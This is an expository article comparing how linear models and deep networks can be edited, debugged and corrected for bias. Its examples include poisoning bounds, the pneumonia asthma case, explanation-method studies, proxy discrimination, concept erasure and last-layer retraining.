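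Ordinary training does not use this formula, so it may change other predictions. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, measured how one training step on an example x changes the prediction for another case x′. They compared networks with max(0, s) hidden units with networks of the same size that had no such nonlinearity, and which were therefore linear models. For the linear networks:

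change at x′ / change at x = (x · x′ + 1) / (‖x‖² + 1)

In a wide nonlinear network with one hidden layer and random weights, this ratio is multiplied by the share of the hidden units active for x that are also active for x′. If x is 1 and x′ is −10, the linear network's prediction for x′ moves 4.5 times as far as its prediction for x, in the opposite direction. In the nonlinear network, about 28% of the units active for x are also active for x′, which reduces the factor to about 1.3.

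He and Su trained linear and nonlinear networks on two artificial datasets. In the nonlinear networks, the effect of a training step faded steadily with distance from the example used in that step, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.92 between distance and effect. In the linear networks, the correlations were −0.48 and −0.14. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) reports that, from very early in training, steps mainly affect related cases.

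These results support the idea that networks can learn exceptions locally, but a developer can't tell from them which cases a large language model will treat as related.

### Which weights can added data produce?

A developer who can add training data but not edit weights faces a different limit on which weights they can produce. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) examines how much data someone must add before retraining can produce a chosen set of weights. The paper is about data poisoning, the deliberate use of bad training data to damage a model, but its theorem covers any target weights.

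Let w be the target weights and g the average gradient of the loss on the original data at those weights. Let g′ be the average gradient on the added data, and ε the amount of added data as a share of the original. Training can settle at w only if the gradients cancel:

g + εg′ = 0

In least squares, an added example's gradient is proportional to (w · x − y)x, which can be any vector if features and labels can take any values. Any positive share of added data, however small, can therefore cancel g if the examples are sufficiently extreme.

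Logistic regression has a threshold. In the direction of w, an example with margin m contributes −m/(1 + e^m) to the gradient, which is never below −0.278. If w · g is positive, the gradients can cancel only if:

ε ≥ (w · g) / 0.278

If w · g is 0.14, for example, the added data must amount to at least half of the original data. w · g is positive when shrinking the target weights would improve their fit to the original data, as happens when they make many confident errors. If w · g is negative, any amount of added data is enough. *The poison of dimensionality* states that a single added example could produce certain weights, but with ordinary yes-or-no labels, this threshold rules out some of them.

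Lu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the last layer of a deep network, but this gives only a necessary condition. The gradients for the earlier layers must also cancel, and even then training may end at a different minimum.

They tested the theory by choosing weights that made each model less accurate, adding data designed to produce those weights, and retraining. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. The first three models classify handwritten digits, and the two ResNets classify photographs.

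| Model | Loss with target weights | 3% added | 10% added | 100% added | Threshold share added | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 115% |
| Three-layer network | 20.0 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.1 | 248% |
| Convolutional network | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 129% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 | 108% |

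At the threshold, every model lost nearly as much accuracy as it did with the target weights, but much of that drop appeared with far less data. For logistic regression, adding data equal to 10% of the original produced 90% of the drop. The theorem limits which exact weights are reachable, so a developer who only wants similar behaviour may need much less data.

The figures don't rank the model families, because each model had a different target. The thresholds also come from the formula for two classes. Lu and colleagues found these thresholds more informative here than the lower ones they could prove for tasks with more classes.

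### Nearest neighbours, additive models and decision trees

A nearest-neighbour model finds the k training examples most similar to a new case and predicts their most common label. The developer can calculate the result of any data edit, because there are no weights to retrain. In *Stability of decision trees and logistic regression*, Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019) prove that the probability that removing one of m training examples changes whether a new case is classified correctly is at most k/m. With five neighbours and 1,000 examples, the probability is at most 0.5%.

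Side effects therefore stay close to the edited examples. Making an exception is easy if the developer can add enough similar examples with the desired label, but broad changes are harder. For example, to make the model ignore a college's default rate, the developer has to remove it from the similarity measure, which can change every applicant's neighbours.

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

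z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) places additive models in the same family as logistic regression, because both add up contributions from features. If a feature's curve consists of fixed steps, such as one value for each age band, the model is linear with one weight per band, so the formulas for predicting the effects of edits still apply. A lender can change the score for applicants aged 20 to 25 without affecting anyone else, which a single weight on age does not allow.

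The change still affects everyone in that age band, whatever their income. As with an ordinary linear model, an exception that depends on two features together needs an extra term that combines them.

In a decision tree, changing the prediction at the end of one path affects only the cases that follow that path, and the developer can list them beforehand. But retraining on slightly different data can change the tree's questions. Suppose a first question about income sorts 81 of 100 loans correctly, and one about the college's default rate sorts 80 correctly, so the tree starts with income. If the developer relabels one loan that only the income question sorted correctly, the counts reverse. The retrained tree then starts with the default rate, and every later question may change too.

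*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) attributes this instability to the many different trees that can predict almost equally well. It gives the example of a doctor who uses a tree, then receives a noticeably different one after the hospital retrains it on data from more patients. Bertsimas and Digalakis measure such changes by matching the paths of two trees and comparing the conditions and predictions along them. In six health-care applications, choosing more stable trees improved stability by 38% on average and reduced predictive power by 4.6%.

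Different trees can make the same predictions. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) notes that trees trained on slightly different data perform equally well if the training set is large enough, but can vary greatly if it is small. According to *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), optimising a whole tree at once makes it slightly more stable than choosing its questions one at a time. Averaging many trees in a random forest improves stability more, but the forest is much harder to read than a single tree.

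Arsov and colleagues also derive a stability limit for single trees. If a tree has v final groups, the probability that removing an example changes whether a new case is classified correctly is at most 1/v. But their proof assumes that the tree's questions stay the same, so it leaves out the main source of instability. They conclude that logistic regression is stable in their sense only if it has a penalty on large weights.

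### When the setting changes

A developer also needs a model's behaviour to hold up when it is used in a new region, hospital or year. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, argue that linear models can have an advantage here. They divide the best possible prediction in each setting into a linear part ℓ, which stays the same, and a nonlinear part, which is g in the training setting and g* in the new one. The linear model uses only ℓ, while the flexible model uses ℓ + g. In the new setting, the difference between their expected squared errors is:

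flexible error − linear error = ‖g‖² − 2⟨g, g*⟩

Here ‖g‖² is the average of g squared, and ⟨g, g*⟩ is the average product of the two nonlinear parts. The linear model is more accurate if ⟨g, g*⟩/‖g‖² is below 1/2, meaning that less than half of the nonlinear pattern carries over. Suppose a lender's network learns that a combination of age and income raises the risk of default, and the effect is 40% as strong in a new region. The network's extra error is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 times ‖g‖², compared with 0.4² = 0.16 times for the linear model. If 70% of the effect carries over, the network's figure is 0.09 and the linear model's is 0.49, so the network is more accurate.

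These calculations assume that both models learned their patterns perfectly. With limited data, the flexible model often has a larger estimation error, and the linear model can then predict more accurately even when more than half of the pattern carries over. Lin and colleagues also assume that the features have the same distribution in both settings and that only the nonlinear part changes. If the link between a college's default rate and its graduates' repayments differs in the new region, a linear model that relies on that link will also make errors.

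The paper presents theory and reviews earlier work but reports no new experiments, and it covers prediction errors, not the effects of edits. Lin and colleagues suggest additive models and shallow trees as intermediate choices. They also recommend testing on a whole region, hospital or period excluded from the training data, because a random sample of the training setting can't show which patterns will carry over to new settings.

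## How does debugging differ between the two kinds of model?

To debug a model, a developer has to notice an error, find its cause, fix it and check the fix for side effects. A linear model makes the last two steps easier because the developer can calculate what a change will do. It can also help with the first two, since someone reading the weights may spot a wrong weight before it harms anybody.

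### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

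Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Without that treatment their risk is much higher, so using a model with this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger.

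The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew they could repair it by retraining without the asthma patients, deleting the asthma feature, or relabeling the asthma patients as deaths. But they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other patterns needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive more intensive care, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could set that weight to zero or make it positive.

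Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the same study. It had a curve for each of 46 features and ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. That improvement was close to the old neural networks' gain of about 0.02 over logistic regression on these data. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and a developer could delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

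### Noticing an error

Test accuracy would not have exposed the asthma problem in any of these models, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. A model that treats asthma as protective predicts their outcomes better than one that doesn't. Someone has to look at what the model has learned and recognise that it is unsuitable for deciding whom to admit.

A doctor can spot a problem in an additive model without knowing what to look for. In one such model, the curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues investigated and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The records apparently coded every normal heart rate as zero.

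This works only if people can read the whole model. The same researchers trained an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They examined only part of it, explaining its predictions for three patients using the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. Such a check could easily miss a harmful term that affects few patients. Some experiments have also found that showing people a model's weights can make them worse at spotting its errors.

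A developer can also partly inspect a neural network trained on patient records by switching the asthma feature on and off in each record and seeing how the prediction changes. Testing all 46 features this way is practical, but they form 1,035 pairs, and the network can also combine three or more features. For a network that processes photographs, the developer has no list of meaningful features to test.

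### Finding the cause

In a linear model, feature j contributes its weight times its value, wⱼxⱼ, to the score. If a loan applicant gets a surprisingly low score, the developer can sort the contributions and see which ones lowered it. This shows exactly how the model calculated the score, though not why training produced those weights.

Deep networks need separate explanation methods, which estimate what an output depends on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods reveal a spurious feature that the user does not already suspect. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. To make faulty networks, they gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding this feature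 to images it had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the marked class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

The study covered three kinds of explanation. Heat maps show which pixels affect the output. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chose, such as "stripe". Influence functions rank the training images that mattered most for a prediction.

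When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, heat maps highlighted it in the faulty networks, but also in networks that didn't rely on it. The researchers scored each heat map by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog photographs, the simplest kind of heat map scored 0.71 with the faulty network and 0.76 with the sound one. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore have tried to repair a fault that didn't exist. All the heat-map methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

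Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious features. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
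|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, the explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential images gave the sound model the same rating.

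Explanations may contain more information than people can use. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each spurious feature, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on images of simple shapes. The classifier learned to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. When the spurious feature was a small square in the corner, the classifier was right 80% of the time with heat maps and 89% with influential images on networks it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. Even on images from the affected class that did not contain the square, it was right 84% and 94% of the time.

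To train this classifier, however, Cardozo and colleagues needed dozens of networks they knew to be faulty. A developer who has only one network and doesn't suspect a particular fault lacks this training data.

### Repairing a linear text classifier

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested whether people can make better repairs if they can see and change a model's weights. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, in this case hockey and baseball. It uses naive Bayes, which estimates the probability of a folder from the words in a message:

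Pr(hockey | message) ∝ Pr(hockey) × Π Pr(wₙ | hockey)^fₙ

Here fₙ is the number of times word wₙ appears in the message, and Π means that the model multiplies the terms for all words. The formula for baseball is the same, so the developer can divide one by the other and take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

z = log [Pr(hockey) / Pr(baseball)] + Σ fₙ log [Pr(wₙ | hockey) / Pr(wₙ | baseball)]

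This is a linear model. The features are the word counts fₙ, each weight is the logarithm of a ratio, and the constant depends on the sizes of the two folders. Applying the sigmoid to z gives the probability that the text is about hockey.

EluciDebug shows each word's probabilities as a pair of bars, which the user can drag up or down. The model calculates a word's probability from its count in the training messages plus a starting count, normally 1, and dragging the bar changes the starting count. Suppose the counts for hockey add up to 100, including 2 for "ice". If a user raises that 2 to 12, the probability of "ice" rises from 2/100 to 12/110, which adds 1.70 to its weight. Because the total also grows, the weight of every other word falls by 0.095, a small side effect that the program can calculate at once.

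The experiment had 77 participants with little or no programming experience. They had 30 minutes to make the sorting as accurate as possible. They started with 1,185 unlabelled messages and five labelled ones in each folder. Forty participants could add words, remove them, change their importance and label messages. The other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

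The classifier started with the ten words that the program rated most informative. The first group then edited this list by hand. For the label-only group, the program selected ten words again after each new label. Each action by the first group improved the F1 score by an average of 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for the label-only group. The final F1 scores were 0.85 for the first group and 0.77 for the label-only group. The first group also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked, averaging 15.8 points out of 24 compared with 10.4. Part of this advantage may have come from a chart of important words that the first group could see while answering. They did poorly on questions about folder size, which the chart did not cover.

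In one comparison, Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, and the label-only group scored higher (0.94) than the group that could also edit word weights (0.87). The label-only participants had labelled 182 messages on average, and the others had labelled 47. Editing weights was more efficient per action, but the larger number of labels gave a better classifier. Both groups used naive Bayes, so the study measures the benefit of access to a linear model's weights and doesn't compare linear models with deep networks.

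### Repairing a deep network

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 studies in which people used explanations to repair language models. In four of them, all using naive Bayes, people's feedback changed the model's parameters without retraining. For deep networks, researchers changed the training data or the training process.

Data edits, such as correcting wrong labels or adding examples that break a false pattern, work with any kind of model. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them. The developer can generate new images in which rackets and people appear separately, then retrain the network.

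Another repair is to penalise the network for relying on parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant, such as the corner of an X-ray with a hospital tag. The developer adds a term R to the training loss L:

L′ = L + λR

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. One choice for R is the squared sensitivity of the output f to each marked pixel:

R = Σ mⱼ(∂f/∂xⱼ)²

Here mⱼ is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest. In a linear model, the sensitivity to xⱼ is the weight wⱼ, so R becomes an ordinary penalty on the weights of marked pixels. If the penalty drives those weights to zero, the model ignores the marked pixels in every image.

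In a deep network, the sensitivity depends on the image, so a low penalty on the training images guarantees much less. Suppose x is the brightness of the tag, 0 when it is absent and 1 when it is present, and the network has learned:

f(x) = max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, x − 0.9)

The output is 0 without the tag and 0.4 with it, but the slope is zero in both cases because making the tag slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the output. The penalty is therefore zero even though the network relies on the tag. To detect this reliance, the developer would have to add and remove the whole tag and compare the outputs.

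Developers can also disable features that the network has learned. In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's FIND method, people look at word clouds for a text classifier's learned features and mark the irrelevant ones. The developer disables these and retrains the network with the remaining features. This resembles setting weights to zero in a linear model, except that people first have to work out what each feature means. A sparse last layer, which uses only a few learned features for each class, leaves them with fewer features to judge. FIND worked better on obvious faults, such as gender bias in a detector of abusive language, than on subtle ones, such as a shift from one type of product review to another.

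At the time of the survey, nobody had tested which of these repairs suits which task or type of network. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also warn that a series of repairs to individual predictions can make a model worse overall.

### Checking an edited curve

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool developed with doctors and data scientists that lets users repair an additive model and check for side effects. The tool displays the model's curves in a web browser, where a user can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, make it rise steadily or remove its effect. The tool then recalculates the model's accuracy, both overall and for the affected cases, and the user can undo any edit.

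The researchers used the tool on a model trained on the pneumonia data. The predicted risk fell sharply after the age of 100, possibly because the data included so few patients that old. A doctor on the team feared that using the model would deny these patients care, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 and caused two new errors, both false alarms, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

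The team then removed the effect of asthma. In this kind of model, each curve averages zero over the training data, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. But developers can't judge whether the asthma edit was right by measuring accuracy on old records, because those records contain the pattern that the edit is meant to remove. A correct edit may even lower that accuracy. Wang and colleagues say developers need to measure how an edited model performs in its intended use, and planned a long-term hospital study of an edited sepsis model.

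An edit can also fail because the user leaves a correlated feature unchanged. If chronic lung disease lowers the predicted risk for the same reason as asthma, a patient with both conditions will still get a score that is too low after the asthma edit. GAM Changer compares the affected patients with all the others and lists the features that differ most, but the user still has to decide which of those features' curves are wrong.

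Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could make this problem worse. Suppose a least-squares model lowers the predicted risk of death by 5 percentage points for asthma and by 1 point for chronic lung disease. Half of the patients with chronic lung disease have asthma, compared with a tenth of the others. Without the asthma feature, retraining changes the effect of lung disease to:

−1 − 5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = −3

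Lung disease has become a proxy for asthma, and the model no longer has the asthma curve that might have alerted a doctor. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, therefore advises developers to keep a suspect feature during training and remove its effect afterwards. In the example, this leaves the effect of lung disease at −1, which the developer can then examine separately.

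People can easily make bad changes with a tool that makes models easy to edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. All seven participants could control the model, but they disagreed about what it should do. Five thought the lower scores made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans, but two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because they did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another participant was unwilling to make the change without asking finance experts.

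### Steering CLIP

Activation steering similarly lets developers of deep networks make a change and see the result immediately. For *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they debugged CLIP, a network that matches images with text descriptions. Seven had never used steering before.

The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split CLIP's internal activity h into components that people can interpret more easily:

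h = Σ aⱼvⱼ + b + error

Each vⱼ is a direction, and aⱼ measures how active that component is for a given image. A slider multiplies aⱼ by a number between 0 and 2, so the user can switch a component off or double it. This is the same as adding αv to h, with α depending on the original aⱼ.

Participants worked on two faults in CLIP. In the first, the model classified objects by words overlaid on the image. In the second, it assigned women to lower-status jobs than men. Participants first saw a ranking of the components that contributed most to the wrong answer, with example images for each, and then got the sliders. All eight corrected both faults, after an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. One participant fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the component responsible.

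The participants could make repairs, but they usually had to try a repair to find out what it would do. Only one understood that the slider multiplied a component's activity, while several others thought they were changing the network's weights. The success rate was high partly because the tasks were easy, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. The misleading text was visible in the image, and the gender bias appeared when a woman replaced a man. The study is therefore weak evidence about faults like the blurred background in Adebayo's experiments.

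Three participants worried that changing one component might affect others. One of them asked for a global score to help users answer the question "is fixing this behavior locally worth the global effects?" Three people also pointed out that correcting one prediction does not show that the repair will work on other images, and one wanted results for a full test set. Each task included only two test images, so the study did not measure how the repairs affected the rest of CLIP's behaviour.

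## Does a bias correction that works on a linear model work on a deep network?

Suppose a lender's old scores follow a linear rule that subtracts 1 point from every member of a certain group. Let g be 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and let z be 1 for applicants who live in one particular district. Half of all applicants live there. Members make up 80% of its residents, compared with 20% of applicants elsewhere, but the district itself has no effect on the score. If the other features are unrelated to g and z, the part of the rule that matters is:

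score = −1·g + 0·z

A least-squares model trained on both columns learns these weights exactly. If the developer then sets the group's weight to zero, the 1-point gap disappears.

If the developer instead deletes the group column and retrains, the model has only the district to go on. The average old score is −0.8 in the district and −0.2 elsewhere, so z gets a weight of −0.6. Since 80% of members live in the district, compared with 20% of non-members, the remaining gap is:

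0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36

The district has become a proxy for the group. Non-members who live there now lose 0.6 points compared with people elsewhere, which did not happen under the old rule.

### Proxies and omitted variables

Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the general formula. If a model leaves out g, whose true weight is β, the weight on z changes by:

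Δ = β · Cov(z, g) / Var(z)

The covariance, Cov, measures how much two features vary together, and the variance, Var, measures how much one feature varies by itself. Here Cov is 0.15 and Var is 0.25, which gives an error of −0.6. Collecting more data does not reduce this error.

Like Caruana with the asthma feature, Žliobaitė recommends keeping the protected attribute during training and then replacing its term with a constant. In an invented example, natives earn 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, and immigrants earn 500 less. A model trained without the ethnicity column starts at 602 and adds 128 per year, so it penalises low education too heavily. Leaving out the column still reduces the average gap between the groups from 760 to 333 in this example, although Žliobaitė warns that doing so is likely to amplify discrimination. Replacing the term with a constant reduces the gap to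 260, all of which comes from differences in education.

Regulators sometimes consider banning proxies as well. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, argue that this gives up useful information, and propose a method that removes proxy effects while predicting more accurately than a ban would allow. The district example shows the trade-off if living in the district has an effect of its own, say −0.5 points:

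| Repair | Weight on district | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Train with the group column, then set its weight to zero | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| Delete the group column and retrain | −1.1 | 0.66 |
| Delete both columns and retrain | none | 0 |

The first repair keeps the district's own effect and removes only the effect that the district's weight would have picked up from the group. Whether the remaining gap of 0.30 is acceptable depends on where the −0.5 came from. It may reflect a real difference in repayment. But if the old underwriters rated the district lower because of who lived there, the labels are biased, and the model learns the same −0.5. Setting the group's weight to zero or deleting its column doesn't correct this. The developer needs better labels, such as records of who repaid.

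The first repair can also leave part of the gap if training penalizes large weights, because the penalty can move part of the group's weight to its proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) also raises this problem. In the original example, where the district has no effect, adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to half the average squared error, with λ = 0.05, gives the group a weight of −0.78 and the district a weight of −0.11. Setting the group's weight to zero then leaves a gap of 0.07.

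The shift in a proxy's weight can also be used to test for proxy discrimination. An auditor fits one regression with the protected attribute and one without it, and checks how much the other weights change. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applied this test to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Every insurer charged more in minority postcodes than in white postcodes of comparable risk, by $34 to $158 a year. With the usual formula for the shift's uncertainty, the test found no proxy discrimination, because that formula treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same prices. With a corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant for all 34 insurers and large enough to flag 16 of them. The data describe postcodes, not individual customers, so they don't show whether any one insurer discriminates.

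An auditor can also use this test on a deep network, because it requires only the model's prices or scores. The repair is harder to transfer, because a network may have no single weight for the group, or may infer the group from a photograph or text.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure tries to remove the group from the network's representation h, the list of numbers that a layer produces. The aim is to edit h so that no linear classifier can recover the attribute from it. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this happens exactly when both groups have the same average representation:

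E[h | g = 1] = E[h | g = 0]

This is equivalent to every number in h having zero covariance with g. The proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing each person's representation with their group's average can't raise a linear classifier's average loss. If the two averages are equal, the classifier then gets the same input for everybody, so it can do no better than a constant guess. If they differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss.

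For two groups, the smallest edit of this kind is:

r(h) = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

Here c lists the covariance of each number in h with g, Σ is the covariance matrix of h, and μ is the average of h. The edit removes one direction from h. If h contains only the district and an unrelated income figure, the edit sets z to 0.5 for everyone and leaves income unchanged. The group can no longer influence the score through z, but the edit also removes any useful information about the district, as a ban would.

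The guarantee covers average loss, but decisions can still differ between groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may rank people by group even when the group averages are equal. Suppose a feature is 1 for 90% of members, −9 for the other 10%, and 0 for all non-members. Both groups average 0, so the method removes nothing. But a lender who approves everyone above 0.5 would approve 90% of members and nobody else. A nonlinear layer could identify every member, since only members have a value other than 0.

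A deep network has many such layers after the edit. *LEACE* therefore also applies the edit to each layer in turn, a method called concept scrubbing. This prevents linear classifiers from reading the concept at any layer, but nonlinear classifiers may still be able to read it.

### What debiasing left in word embeddings

Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) measured a word's gender bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he", and removed this direction from words that should be neutral. Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained embeddings to concentrate gender in one of the numbers, which a developer can then leave out.

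*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested whether the bias was gone. Gonen and Goldberg took the words that had been most male or most female before debiasing, excluding words such as "mother" that have a gender by definition. They first clustered 1,000 of these words into two groups without using gender labels. Then they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words to predict each word's original bias, and tested it on another 4,000.

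| Embedding | Clusters match gender, before | After | Classifier accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender direction removed | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Gender kept in one coordinate | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Debiasing had changed the distance from "nurse" to explicitly female words, but "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that sorts CVs could learn from these associations to favour men, even without using any word for a man or a woman.

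The clustering result is partly due to the direction that the developers chose. If the male and female words had equal averages after debiasing, two simple clusters would be very unlikely to match them so well. So these embeddings almost certainly didn't meet the condition in *LEACE*. An edit that met it would have removed more, though it might still have left patterns that a nonlinear classifier could find.

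### Retraining the last layer

Instead of removing information, a developer can change how the network uses it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose a method called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, on data that contain the spurious feature.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last one.
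3. Take a small set of held-out examples in which every group is the same size, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

The last step trains a linear model, so the tools for predicting the effects of data edits in linear models apply to it. The method can work only if the frozen layers have already learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. A network trained on it had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Even a network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much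 weight.

The next table compares ordinary training, group DRO and last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a spurious sign that two sentences contradict each other. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the groups depend on whom a comment mentions.

| Dataset | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: group DRO | Worst group: last layer | Average: ordinary | Average: last layer |
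|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Last-layer retraining roughly matched group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data. Average accuracy fell on every dataset, by up to 4.9 percentage points. This drop is predictable, since the spurious feature helps on most examples from the original source.

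Retraining should use examples that the network has not been trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues got considerably worse results when they reused training examples, which the network may already fit almost perfectly.

### When the feature is missing

Kirichenko and colleagues also built images from two halves, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder object below. The lower object determined the label, but in the training data the top digit predicted it too. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could identify the lower object with almost the best possible accuracy. When it matched in every training image, this still worked well if the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a photograph of a car or truck. The network had apparently not learned enough about the vehicles for any choice of last-layer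 weights to classify them well, because the top digit was much simpler and was enough to classify every training image.

Sometimes a network has the feature that a correction needs, but the feature is too weak for the correction to work well. Image networks tend to recognise objects by texture, while people use shape. On images whose texture and shape conflict, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images with altered textures, which raised this to 34.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained entirely on the altered images classified by shape 81.4% of the time.

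Later work supports the method in some settings and shows its limits in others. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that features from ordinary training were about as useful as those from specialised methods such as group DRO. Qiu and colleagues (2023) reduced the need for group labels by giving more weight to high-loss held-out examples. But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

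### Control variables in the last layer

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, adapt the linear repair more directly. They assume that the outcome is the sum of an effect f of the network's input x, such as a brain scan, and an effect k of a known attribute g, such as age. They prove that a network trained only on x then learns:

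f(x) + E[k(g) | x]

The second term is the part of the attribute's effect that the network can predict from the input. In the district example, x is the district, f is zero and k(g) is −g. The second term is then −0.8 in the district and −0.2 elsewhere, so a network would learn the same proxy as the linear model.

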